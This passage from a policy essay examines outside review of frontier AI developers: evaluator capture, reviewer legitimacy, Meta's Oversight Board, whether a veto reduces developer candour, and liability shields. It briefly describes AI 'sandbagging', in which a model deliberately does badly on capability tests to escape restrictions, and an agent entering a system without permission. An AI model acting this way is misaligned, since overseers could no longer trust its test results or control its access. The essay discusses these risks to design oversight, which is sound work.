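The essay's argument about burden of proof supports giving outside reviewers more power at least as much as it supports abandoning them, since a veto could put the burden back on the developer. But a veto would also make capturing the reviewer more valuable. A company has little reason to pressure an evaluator that can only publish a critical report, but far more if the evaluator can hold up a product worth billions. A funding arrangement that keeps METR independent enough for its present role might therefore be inadequate for a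 reviewer with a veto.

### Signs of capture

An observer can look for several warning signs without seeing any confidential evidence. Each could also have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, its staff or its investors supply a growing share of an evaluator's income | Yearly funding disclosures | Few other donors support this work |
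| Evaluators often take jobs at companies they have just reviewed | Staff lists and public career histories | Few other employers need their skills |
| Test results cluster just below the developer's thresholds | Published results for many models | The developer limited the models' abilities to stay below them |
| Disagreements with a second evaluator nearly always favour the developer | Repeated tests | The second evaluator is unusually strict |
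| A developer replaces an evaluator soon after a critical report | Announcements of new evaluators | The developer needed different expertise |
| An evaluator gets less access after criticizing a developer | The description of access in each report | The later model involves more sensitive secrets |

METR's next review of Anthropic will be an early test of whether evaluators can criticise a developer without losing access. If Anthropic lets METR finish the check on computing power that it cancelled in the autumn, that will be good evidence that they can. If METR sees less than it did last time, Anthropic should have to explain why.

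## Making the reviewer answerable to the public

Suppose a skilled and honest team blocks a model that a hundred million people would have used. Most of those people had no part in choosing the team and cannot replace it. They may reasonably ask what gives the team the right to decide for them and who can correct its mistakes.

### Where a reviewer's authority comes from

A reviewer can claim authority because the company agreed to the review, because it knows more than others about the danger, because its members come from the groups the decision affects, or because elected legislators gave it the power. No current candidate has all four of these sources of authority.

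| Reviewer | Company's consent | Expertise | Representation | Democratic mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Yes, but the company can withdraw it | Strong | Little | None |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes, in the company's charter | Broad, but mostly outside AI | Little, since trustees choose their successors | None |
| The industry body planned in September | Yes from its founders, not from their rivals | Strong | Undecided | None unless Congress acts |
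| CAISI | Still needed for testing | Some, within a small budget | Indirect, and only for Americans | Partial, since no law lets it block a model |

A company that agrees to give a reviewer a veto has little ground to complain when the reviewer uses it. But that agreement gives the reviewer no authority over rivals that haven't signed it, and customers and bystanders haven't consented to it either.

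Expertise helps a reviewer estimate a risk, but not decide how much risk the public should accept. Evaluators might establish that a model that speeds up medical research would also raise the yearly chance of a major cyberattack from 1% to 2%. Whether the faster research is worth that increase depends on what people value, and a security engineer has no special authority on that.

Representation is hard because the people who want oversight of AI differ considerably. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters from July to October 2026. One had 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier developers. Another had 84, mostly from academics and campaigners outside Europe and North America. All four supported independent oversight, but their priorities differed, and few people signed more than one. The letter with 84 signatures, which Pielemeier's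 organization helped to lead, gave more attention to inequality and to countries whose regulators lack resources.

A democratic mandate is the best basis for binding a company against its will. Private reviewers can acquire one indirectly, through a licence like the one in the FRONTIER Act. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals in which the state would also set the safety results that licensed reviewers check for. Leicht's *send them in* urges the US government to empower outside evaluators and secure their access to developers. If the law required reviewers to hold a licence, the public could remove a bad reviewer by electing legislators who would revoke its licence. People in other countries would still have no vote, even if they used the same models.

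### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Meta's Oversight Board is a group of about 20 people from around the world who rule on whether the company was right to remove or keep particular posts. Meta, then called Facebook, created it after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and accusations that the company's carelessness had contributed to the massacre of the Rohingya in Myanmar.

Meta chose the Oversight Board's first co-chairs, then picked the other original members with them. Under the Board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023), a committee of the Board now selects new members and a group of trustees appoints them, but Meta still appoints the trustees.

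Meta also supplies all the money, through a trust. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* lists $130 million at the launch, $150 million in 2022, and at least $30 million a year for three years under a 2024 commitment. Even $30 million a year is about twice CAISI's budget. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the Board's co-chair, Carozza, announced that a further payment would cover its work through 2028. Meta cannot take back money it has put in the trust, but it decides how much to give next time, after reading reports on how well the Board is working.

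The Board's power to bind Meta is narrow. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), Meta has seven days to carry out a ruling to remove or restore a post, unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but can reject. The Board cannot review WhatsApp messages or cases where a ruling could expose Meta to prosecution. Meta can refuse a request for information if it decides that the Board doesn't reasonably need it.

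### What the Board has achieved

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two members of the Board, reports that the Board has issued more than 200 rulings and more than 300 recommendations. By its own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) counts 326 recommendations that the company had answered by the end of 2025. If the 75% applies to those, Meta did not adopt about 80 of them. The percentage also counts a clearer notice to users the same as a major change of policy.

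In the podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Yoshino said that Meta had always obeyed the board's binding rulings, but that its recommendations had mattered more. Many of the rulings corrected obvious mistakes that Meta's moderators had missed, whereas a recommendation could change how the company handled all similar posts. For example, after a case about an altered video of Joe Biden, Meta began labelling manipulated media.

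Most rulings probably cost Meta very little. Yoshino described one exception, a ruling on a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents. Although the Board feared that he might ban Facebook in response, it ordered Meta to remove the video. Meta removed it but rejected the Board's advice to suspend his accounts. A frontier developer could lose far more each time a reviewer blocked a model, so Meta's compliance with rulings on 200 posts is only weak evidence that a developer would obey a veto.

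### What critics say about the Board

Before the Board began work, New America's *Facebook’s Final Charter for Its Content Oversight Board Takes Encouraging Steps* (2019) argued that the charter gave too little priority to transparency and accountability.

The criticism grew in January 2025, when Meta cut back fact-checking and loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration without asking the Board. A coalition of more than 250 campaigners, fact-checkers and others called on all the members to resign, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. Fast Company's *What does Meta’s Oversight Board even do?* (2025) quotes a spokesman for another group of critics, who said that Meta had ignored the Board and "the experiment has failed". The members stayed, but in April they sharply criticized the changes as hasty, according to Reuters' *Meta’s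 oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

Meta had kept its promises to the Board, because the Board's binding power never covered general policy. An AI company could copy this arrangement by letting outsiders overrule individual chatbot answers while keeping every release decision for itself. It could then truthfully advertise a board with binding powers, even though the board had no say over the most dangerous decisions.

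Before he joined the Board, Yoshino worried that it might serve as a "heat shield", protecting Meta from criticism and regulation. He says he has seen no evidence that it delayed any law. That is some reassurance, but there would be little evidence if it had kept legislators from drafting one. He also argues that the Board gives outsiders a limited view into Meta that they would otherwise lack. Klonick, a law professor who studied the Board's creation from inside the company, said that some senior managers who had tried to stop the Board came to value it.

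### Advice from the Board's members to AI companies

Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up bodies that make specific decisions and publish their reasons. Members would come from around the world and serve fixed terms, and the company could not take back their funding. They would apply standards that the company could not change at will. Yoshino and Lemos praise Anthropic's trust as innovative but criticize its secrecy and its trustees' one-year terms.

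Nossel, another Board member, is more concerned with individual users in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. She wants them to get an explanation when a model refuses a request, and a way to challenge the refusal. She returned to the design of independent oversight in September, in *Tying Tech to the Mast*. On 1 October the whole Oversight Board addressed AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance (2026), the Board called for overseers who have diverse backgrounds, do not work in isolation and are independent of the companies they oversee.

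The Board meets that last condition only in part. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member admits that the Board's dependence on Meta's money is a weakness, and that the Board needs fewer lawyers and more members from outside Europe and North America. The article proposes open nominations and a fund that the whole industry would pay into.

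The members may also benefit if companies take their advice. Bell (2026) reported in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* that the Board was trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. Quartz (2026) noted that the Board would have to change its legal documents before working for other companies, and that Meta might not agree.

Yoshino said the other companies he approached turned him down, partly because they saw the Board as Meta's creation and partly because they could read its opinions without paying. Several platforms told Klonick that they had considered creating their own boards but decided their reputations weren't bad enough to need one. Yoshino expects AI companies to wait for a crisis too. If he is right, voluntary boards will arrive too late to prevent the first disaster, which is a good reason to require outside review by law.

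The comparison also has a more basic limit. The Board can judge Meta's rules against international human rights law, which governments have developed over decades. No comparable standard specifies how likely a catastrophe must be before a company has to hold back a model. The Board members' experience is therefore more useful for designing a reviewer's procedures than for choosing the standard it applies.

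### Terms, reasons and appeals

Members of the Oversight Board serve staggered three-year terms, up to nine years in total, so that nobody can replace everyone at once. The trustees automatically renew members who want to continue and have done the work their contracts require. Without that rule, a member who wanted another term would have a reason to please whoever granted it. A body that reviews AI developers could avoid this problem by limiting members to a single term of about five years, though it would lose scarce experts sooner.

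The trustees can remove a member early for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a ruling. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants evaluators inside AI companies to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to keep their funding after an unflattering report. Immunity from lawsuits should cover a reviewer's honest mistakes, but not corruption or leaks.

The Board publishes a plain explanation of each ruling and includes the views of members who disagreed. It keeps the names of the panel that decided the case secret to protect them. An AI reviewer should probably name its members, so that readers can check whether anyone who blocked a model had a stake in a rival. It could publish its reasons within a few days and give the secret evidence only to whoever hears an appeal. It should also give reasons when it approves a model, since a careless approval could do more harm than a mistaken block.

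The right to appeal should cover approvals as well. If only developers could appeal, reviewers would learn that they had to defend every block but could approve models without being challenged. Meta's Oversight Board accepts appeals both from the person who posted something and from a person who reported it. For AI, a state attorney general or another government's testing institute could be allowed to appeal an approval.

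An appeal also has to be quick. The Board allows up to 90 days to select an ordinary case and aims to decide it within another 90. In that time, a leading AI developer might release three more models. The Board's expedited procedure takes at most 30 days. The Board can also send a draft ruling to a new panel if a majority of all members want it reconsidered. This can catch a panel's mistake, but not one that most members share, so an AI reviewer would also need an outside court or tribunal above it.

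METR has a good test for conflicts of interest. Its staff write down the details of each conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies the test to the whole field. He asks how people would feel if investors in oil companies funded charities that created the groups judging those companies. Many would be suspicious even if every individual behaved well. METR's staff have to guess what an outsider would think, but a reviewer with a veto could ask a small panel of people from outside the field.

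### Whether a veto gives someone too much power

The June order against Fable 5 showed how officials could use a power to block models as a political weapon. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued soon afterwards that the United States had in effect begun to license frontier models, and that even the administration did not seem to know how a company could qualify. Without written requirements, officials could call a political punishment a safety measure. The founding member's article in Just Security describes Gabon's suspension of Facebook and TikTok, which the government justified by citing false information and cyberbullying, as a case of officials drifting into censorship.

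But if nobody outside the company has a veto, a few executives decide, and the public didn't choose them either. Their defenders can reply that companies don't normally need a public mandate to sell a product, because customers who dislike it can buy something else. But that choice doesn't protect people who are harmed by a product they never use.

A reviewer with a veto can stop a release but cannot order one, so a dangerous model reaches the public only if both the developer and the reviewer make a mistake. But a single reviewer would have more power over useful models than any executive has now, because it could block every developer's releases. Yoshino thinks that no single body should have that much authority over AI. Several reviewers could share the authority, provided that developers did not choose which one reviewed them.

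The most harmful misuse of a reviewer's power would be to block one company's models while approving similar ones from its rivals, because the reviewer would then be choosing who won the market. Outsiders might be able to detect this by counting how many of each company's models were blocked. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year, and the reviewer blocks four of the 30. If every model were equally likely to fail, the chance that all four came from the same developer would be only about 0.3%. But if the reviewer blocked just two, the chance that both came from the same developer would be 17%, so that pattern wouldn't show bias. Blocks will probably be rare, so outsiders would have to compare the published reasons to check whether similar evidence had led to the same decision for other companies.

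A legislature could reduce the danger further by writing the standard itself, leaving individual decisions to reviewers whom neither the developers nor the president could dismiss at will, and letting a court overturn decisions that did not follow the standard. It could also question the reviewers in public every year about the models they had approved and blocked. Reviewers would still make mistakes, but the public would know who had made each decision and why, which it often does not know when executives decide alone.

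## Checking whether a veto makes developers less candid

Even a reviewer who answers to a court and a legislature gets most of its evidence from the developer. Today a developer that finds a worrying ability in its own model can report it and release the model anyway. If a reviewer could block the release, the same finding could cost the company months of sales. A veto could therefore damage the information it depends on, and the company would not have to lie. It could:

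- run fewer tests, or weaker ones
- set its danger thresholds higher or word them more vaguely
- discuss bad results in meetings and leave them out of reports
- send documents through its lawyers, so that it can claim they are confidential legal advice
- release a model in small steps. If a gain of 5 points on some benchmark triggers a review, five updates of 4 points each add 20 points without one.

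Weak tests may be the hardest of these to notice. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a test shows only the minimum a model can do, so a poor test of a dangerous model can give the same result as a good test of a safe one. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them after several.

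### Why a company might prefer not to know

Suppose a developer can run a free, optional test that has a 10% chance of finding a problem, and fixing the problem would be worth $5 million to the company. Without a veto, the test is worth 0.1 × $5 million, or $0.5 million on average. With a veto, finding the problem also leads to a hold that costs the company $8 million, so running the test loses an average of 0.1 × ($8 million − $5 million), or $0.3 million. A company that considered only its own money would skip the test.

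The developer would run the test if the expected penalty for skipping it exceeded $0.3 million. If inspectors notice one skipped test in 20, the fine has to exceed $6 million. If the chance of finding a problem is 50% instead of 10%, running the test loses the developer $1.5 million on average, and the fine has to exceed $30 million. A fixed fine is therefore least effective for the models most likely to have problems.

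The reviewer could also make testing more attractive. If the hold cost less than $5 million, the company would gain from testing even without the threat of a fine. Another way is to reward clean results with a faster review. In the original example, the test finds nothing 90% of the time, so a reward worth about $0.33 million would be enough.

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model a related problem, in which a company can pay to learn how risky its product is. Requiring the company to disclose what it learns helps customers, but it also leads companies to test less, because they can no longer keep bad results to themselves. Either effect can be larger. A veto makes bad results even worse for a developer, because an outside party can then block its decisions as well.

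The problem would disappear if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but real rules have gaps. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules required bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one.

### A power to block without a duty to test

American chemicals law was once close to the situation in the example. From 1976 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict or ban a new chemical, but the manufacturer usually did not have to test it first. The manufacturer only had to give 90 days' notice and hand over any test results it already had. The GAO, Congress's investigative office, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that only about 15% of the notices included health or safety data. For most of the others, the EPA had to estimate the danger by comparing the new chemical with similar molecules.

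Some tests took more than a year or cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so companies had reasons to skip them even if they didn't fear a ban. The figures don't show how much each motive mattered, but they show that a power to block doesn't produce evidence by itself. The EPA could also restrict some chemicals on the grounds that it had too little information about them, yet the GAO later found that it did not often use its authority to get more. Manufacturing Dive reports that a 2016 amendment gave the agency authority to test and review new chemicals.

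### What banks tell their supervisors

Bank supervisors have strong powers but still need banks to speak openly, so American courts keep much of the conversation between them secret. The leading explanation comes from the D.C. Circuit's *In Re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992), in which shareholders who accused a bank of hiding bad loans wanted to see its supervisors' reports. The judges reasoned that supervision consists mostly of informal comments and replies, which would become less frank if outsiders could read them. In 1991, for example, one agency supervised about 3,800 banks and issued only 83 formal orders to stop a practice.

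The secrecy covers the supervisors' opinions and recommendations but not plain facts, and a judge can override it for a good reason. An outside reviewer could likewise keep its early discussions with an AI developer private while publishing the test results.

However, the judges did not measure how much secrecy helps, and regulators now seem to think banks can manage with less. The OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026) still calls confidentiality necessary for candid exchanges, but proposes releasing some older information and letting banks share more confidential information. Another regulator, the FDIC, has proposed similar changes to the sharing rules, according to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026).

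Secrecy also doesn't reduce a bank's fear of the supervisor itself. A study of German banks comes closer to testing the effect of that fear. From 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A higher estimate required the bank to fund the loan with more of its own capital, which is expensive. Banks moved their loans to this system in stages, so for a while one bank's estimate for a company could affect that bank's capital requirement while another bank's estimate for the same company did not.

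Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared banks' risk estimates for the same company in the same year. The estimates were 22 to 29% lower where they affected the capital requirement. Banks charged similar or higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, which suggests that they knew the true risk. The understatement was largest where banks had the most to gain from it.

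Banks did not generally lower their estimates for existing borrowers when they switched systems. The errors were larger for loans issued after the reform, and Behn and colleagues think the new incentives made the models themselves less accurate. An AI developer's safety results could become less accurate in a similar way, without anyone falsifying them, if staff chose slightly easier tests each time.

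These findings are a strong reason not to base a veto on a developer's own risk estimates. German supervisors had approved the banks' models in advance, so approving a developer's testing process would not be enough either. The researchers could compare the banks' estimates with actual defaults, but nobody can check an estimate of catastrophic risk that way before a catastrophe happens.

### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

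In December 1974 a TWA flight descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines.

NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* traces the national reporting system to this crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognized that pilots would not trust a system run by the agency that could punish them, so it asked NASA, which had no such power, to collect the reports. A pilot who reports within ten days gets limited immunity from penalties, and the FAA may not ask NASA who sent the report. The protection does not cover crimes, deliberately unsafe acts or accidents.

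By 2002 NASA had received more than 558,000 reports and sent out about 4,000 alerts. People will evidently report many mistakes even in an industry with a powerful regulator. But without a comparison group of pilots who had to report to the FAA, we can't tell how much it helped to keep the reports separate from the regulator. NASA also warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong.

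Airlines run their own reporting programmes as well. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 of them at 262 operators. According to NASA, a company running such a programme may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad. An AI developer would face the same temptation. Immunity might encourage an engineer to report that an AI agent had entered a system without permission, but the company would still have a reason to keep the incident quiet.

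Reports are harder to anonymize when there are only a handful of frontier developers, since a few details could identify the company. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests replacing written accounts with categories broad enough that each contains several reports. That would protect the people involved, but other developers couldn't learn how to prevent the same failure from a category such as "unauthorized access".

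### How Volkswagen deceived a regulator with a veto

The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the EPA. The agency therefore had a veto over Volkswagen's products. After 2006, Volkswagen's engineers realized that they could not design a diesel engine that both met stricter American limits and attracted enough buyers.

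Volkswagen employees wrote software that recognized the published emissions test routine and turned the emission controls fully on only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Routine checks by the company and the EPA did not reveal the fraud. University researchers found the excess emissions in 2014 by measuring cars on the road. Volkswagen staff then gave regulators misleading explanations for more than 18 months, and the company destroyed documents.

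One scandal cannot show how often companies cheat, but it shows that a veto protects poorly when the company knows the test in advance. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) describes "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities to avoid restrictions. An AI developer could then pass on false results without knowing it. Outsiders also cannot test a model that only the developer's staff use, whereas the university researchers could test a car without Volkswagen's permission.

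### How a veto can improve the evidence

A developer that has to prove its model safe needs evidence. If the reviewer in the earlier example refused to approve any untested model, the company would run the test, because skipping it would guarantee a hold costing $8 million, while testing would lose the company $0.3 million on average.

Strict oversight can also lead companies to correct their records. Costello, Granja and Weber (2019), in *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*, compared American banks under strict and lenient state regulators, judging leniency by how each state's ratings differed from federal ratings of the same banks. Chicago Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?* reports that banks under strict regulators were significantly more likely to correct their accounts, and that the effect grew in 2007, when the first signs of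 the housing crisis appeared. More corrections mean that regulators found and fixed more errors, but they don't show that the banks had been more open in the first place.

The burden of proof also encourages a company to collect favourable results. For example, a developer could run ten tests and submit only the best eight. Developers are not fully candid even without a veto, as METR found when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. A veto could improve or worsen this, depending on how much the reviewer can check.

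### Remedies

Each way of avoiding a veto calls for a different remedy, and none of the remedies is complete.

| What the developer might do | Remedy | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run fewer or weaker tests | The reviewer sets the minimum tests and effort, and repeats some of them | The list omits a new danger |
| Raise its thresholds | The reviewer has to approve changes | The original threshold was too high |
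| Write less down | The developer must register tests in advance and explain any it cancels | Staff try a test informally before registering it |
| Use lawyers to keep documents secret | The law lets the reviewer see them without making them available to others | The company delays handing them over |
| Release in small steps | The reviewer compares each version with the last one it fully reviewed | Use changes while the model stays the same |

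Required tests should come before a duty to disclose, or at least with it, because a duty to disclose on its own gives a company a reason not to look for problems. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that outsiders run the first tests, the developer then runs its own, and the outsiders review those and follow up. A developer could not gain much by avoiding a test that outsiders had already run.

American banking law already applies a version of the remedy to legal documents. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It?* explains that a bank can show its regulator confidential legal advice without losing the right to withhold it from others. Without a similar rule, a developer's lawyers would have good reason to advise against sharing information with the reviewer, since it might come up in a lawsuit. Even banks struggle to keep supervisory records out of court, according to *Why the Bank Examination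 Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended*.

*Beyond Training* (2026) recommends handling incident reports as aviation does, with separate operators, regulators and investigators. It warns that without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicize them. A body with no power over releases could collect reports from AI developers' staff and look for patterns. If a report revealed an urgent danger, the body would have to tell the reviewer, but not who reported it. This should protect the person who made the report without shielding the model from review. European aviation rules already combine a duty to report with protection from punishment, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests a similar approach for the incident reports that the EU AI Act requires.

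Separation can go too far, though. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings are published. Such a clause could persuade a nervous company to try a voluntary review. Under a veto, however, it would let the company hide a bad result and look for another reviewer, so the model should stay on hold if the developer withdraws.

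Surprise checks address the weakness that Volkswagen exploited. After the scandal, EPA (2015) told manufacturers to expect extra tests under any conditions a driver might reasonably meet. An AI reviewer could run unannounced tests on models already in use, including those only employees use. It should also use new tests after a developer fixes a problem. Barnett and Thiergart warn of strong pressure to find quick, incomplete fixes once a model has crossed a red line.

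The wording of a standard also matters because companies can game some rules by randomizing, as *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose a model has to refuse at least 90% of harmful requests about cyberattacks and at least 90% of those about biology. One model refuses 99% and 82%, and another refuses 82% and 99%, so both fail. A company that sent each request to one of them at random would score about 90.5% on both topics and pass, but an attacker who repeated a request would soon reach the model that is weaker on that topic. The rule could prevent this by rejecting any mixture of models that each fail on their own.

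### Signs that candour is falling

An observer would need figures from before the veto began, so a legislature should start collecting them at least a year earlier. Several changes would then be worth investigating:

- The developer spends fewer hours testing each model even though its models are becoming more capable.
- Outsiders get much better results from a model soon after its release than the developer reported.
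- The developer advertises abilities to customers that its safety reports describe as weak or uncertain. This resembles the German banks' habit of charging high interest on loans they had rated as safe.
- Thresholds rise, or their wording becomes vaguer, shortly before a new model would have crossed them.
- Many updates stop just short of the size that triggers a review.
- Test reports get shorter, and lawyers' names appear on more of them. Only the reviewer is likely to see this.
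- The developer reports fewer incidents, but customers and researchers find as many as before.

Comparing incidents before and after the veto requires both the developer's own count and the number outsiders find. Suppose a developer used to report about 20 incidents a quarter and reports 10 in the first quarter after the veto begins. If incidents occur independently and the underlying rate hasn't changed, the chance of 10 or fewer is only about 1%. The company may have become safer, or its staff may be reporting fewer of the incidents that occur. If outsiders still find five incidents a quarter, as they did before, reduced reporting is the more likely explanation.

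## Deciding whether outside approval should limit liability

If a model harms people and they sue, the developer's dealings with its reviewer may come up in court. A developer that passed a strict review will want the review to count in its favor. It may ask legislators for a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from some liability if it meets a stated condition, such as passing a review.

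The lawsuits that matter most are negligence and product liability cases. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. In a product liability case, the victim must show that the product had a defect, such as a dangerous design or a missing warning, and the company may have to pay even if it was careful. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Both kinds of lawsuit compensate victims and give companies a financial reason to prevent harm.

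A reviewer's approval could affect such a case in several ways:

- It has no effect, and the court judges the company's conduct without it.
- It counts as evidence of reasonable care, which the jury weighs with everything else.
- It creates a presumption that the company took reasonable care, which the victim can rebut.
- It caps the damages, so the victims of a large disaster might recover only part of their losses.
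- It gives the company full immunity.

### Two medical cases with opposite results

American courts have reached opposite conclusions about whether FDA approval protects a product's manufacturer from lawsuits. In one case, a balloon catheter made by Medtronic burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during heart surgery. He and his wife sued, and in 2008 the Supreme Court ruled for the company by eight votes to one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the FDA's approval barred many claims, including negligence in designing, testing and labelling the device, wherever they would add to the FDA's requirements.

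The second case concerned Diana Levine, a professional musician who lost an arm after an injection of the drug Phenergan. The FDA approved the drug's label in 1955 and later approved changes to it, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wyeth v Levine* (2009). A Vermont jury still found that the label did not warn adequately about the method of injection, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

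The main difference was that Congress had barred states in 1976 from adding their own requirements for medical devices but had passed no such clause for prescription drugs. The device maker also had less control than the drug company. Quimbee's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* notes that the maker of an approved device may not make a change that affects safety without the FDA's permission. Faegre Drinker (2009) explains that a drug company is responsible for its label "at all times", and that nothing indicated the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning for Phenergan.

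A frontier developer usually has the kind of control the drug company had. It can add a safeguard after release, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, so an earlier approval is a poor excuse for ignoring a new danger. If the reviewer had to approve every change, the developer would have a better claim to protection from liability, at least for harm that occurred while it waited for permission to fix the problem.

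Congress should also state clearly how approval affects liability. The Supreme Court decided the Riegel case 32 years after Congress passed the clause at issue, and AI developers and their victims would both benefit from a quicker answer.

### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

California's SB 813 originally offered legal protection to companies that volunteered to meet safety standards set by private panels and earned certification, according to the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author. In the March 2025 version, certification was a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage unless the misconduct was intentional.

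The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars onto public streets anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The committee also worried that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. The bill's sponsor, an organization called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

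A group of academics and other experts supported the bill, arguing that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies and that companies need legal clarity. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that a company could already tell a court it had followed good standards, and that victims should not lose their rights because of poor ones. The reply is persuasive because careful companies could still cite a good review in their defense, while passing a bad review would not protect careless companies.

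In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Victims could overcome it with contrary evidence. They already have to prove carelessness in a negligence case, so the presumption might have done little more than help judges dismiss weak cases early. By July 2026 the presumption was gone too. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a bill that kept a milder protection, under which failing to meet one of the new standards would not by itself make a company liable.

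Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported it, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared that a separate California system would fragment regulation. The final wording, given in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that follows the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The law does not require audits, and without the liability shield companies have less reason to volunteer for them, though a good audit could still help them with customers or a jury.

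### Illinois, Congress and Amodei

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they met certain conditions (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). According to BillTrack50, a developer could meet the conditions by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Wired report that OpenAI backed the bill, and that critical harms meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage.

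A careless developer might therefore have to pay for an accident that injured 50 people but not for one that injured 500. Most arguments for outside review concern these larger disasters. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would create a system for reporting incidents and make developers liable for some harms to children.

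The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend models, would not shield developers from liability. A developer could satisfy its reviewer and still have to defend itself in court. The bill's ban on new state duties for developers would leave "generally applicable laws" in force. Negligence law is generally applicable, so victims should still be able to sue. However, in the Riegel case the Supreme Court treated ordinary injury claims as state requirements, and a developer might argue that a verdict about poor testing creates the kind of new duty the bill would ban. Congress could avoid years of argument by naming negligence and product liability among the laws that stay in force.

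The bill would also give victims useful evidence, because the largest developers would have to publish a redacted copy of each reviewer's report within 30 days of receiving it. If a company released a model after a reviewer had called a safeguard inadequate, it would have trouble persuading a jury that it had been careful. Ignoring a review could therefore become expensive, even if the review were only advisory.

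Dario Amodei opposes a liability shield, although his company would benefit from one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies". Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. He also thinks liability alone is not enough. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage and agrees on both points.

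### How a shield changes a developer's choices

Suppose an accident would cause $1 billion in damage, and a $3 million precaution would cut the chance of it from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution prevents $5 million of damage on average, so it is worth taking. A developer liable for all the damage would take it, because it would save $5 million by spending $3 million. A developer shielded from liability for half the damage would save only $2.5 million, so it would not take it. The incentive to take the precaution disappears once the shield covers more than 40% of the damage.

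A reviewer can refuse to approve the model without the precaution, but may not notice that it is missing. Suppose a developer that gets caught has to add the precaution and also loses 2 because of the delay. The table shows how often the reviewer must catch a missing precaution before skipping it leaves the developer worse off on average.

| Share of the damage shielded | Liability saved by the precaution | How often the reviewer must notice that it is missing |
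|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Never |
| 50% | 2.5 | 20% of the time |
| 75% | 1.25 | 47% of the time |
| 100% | 0 | 60% of the time |

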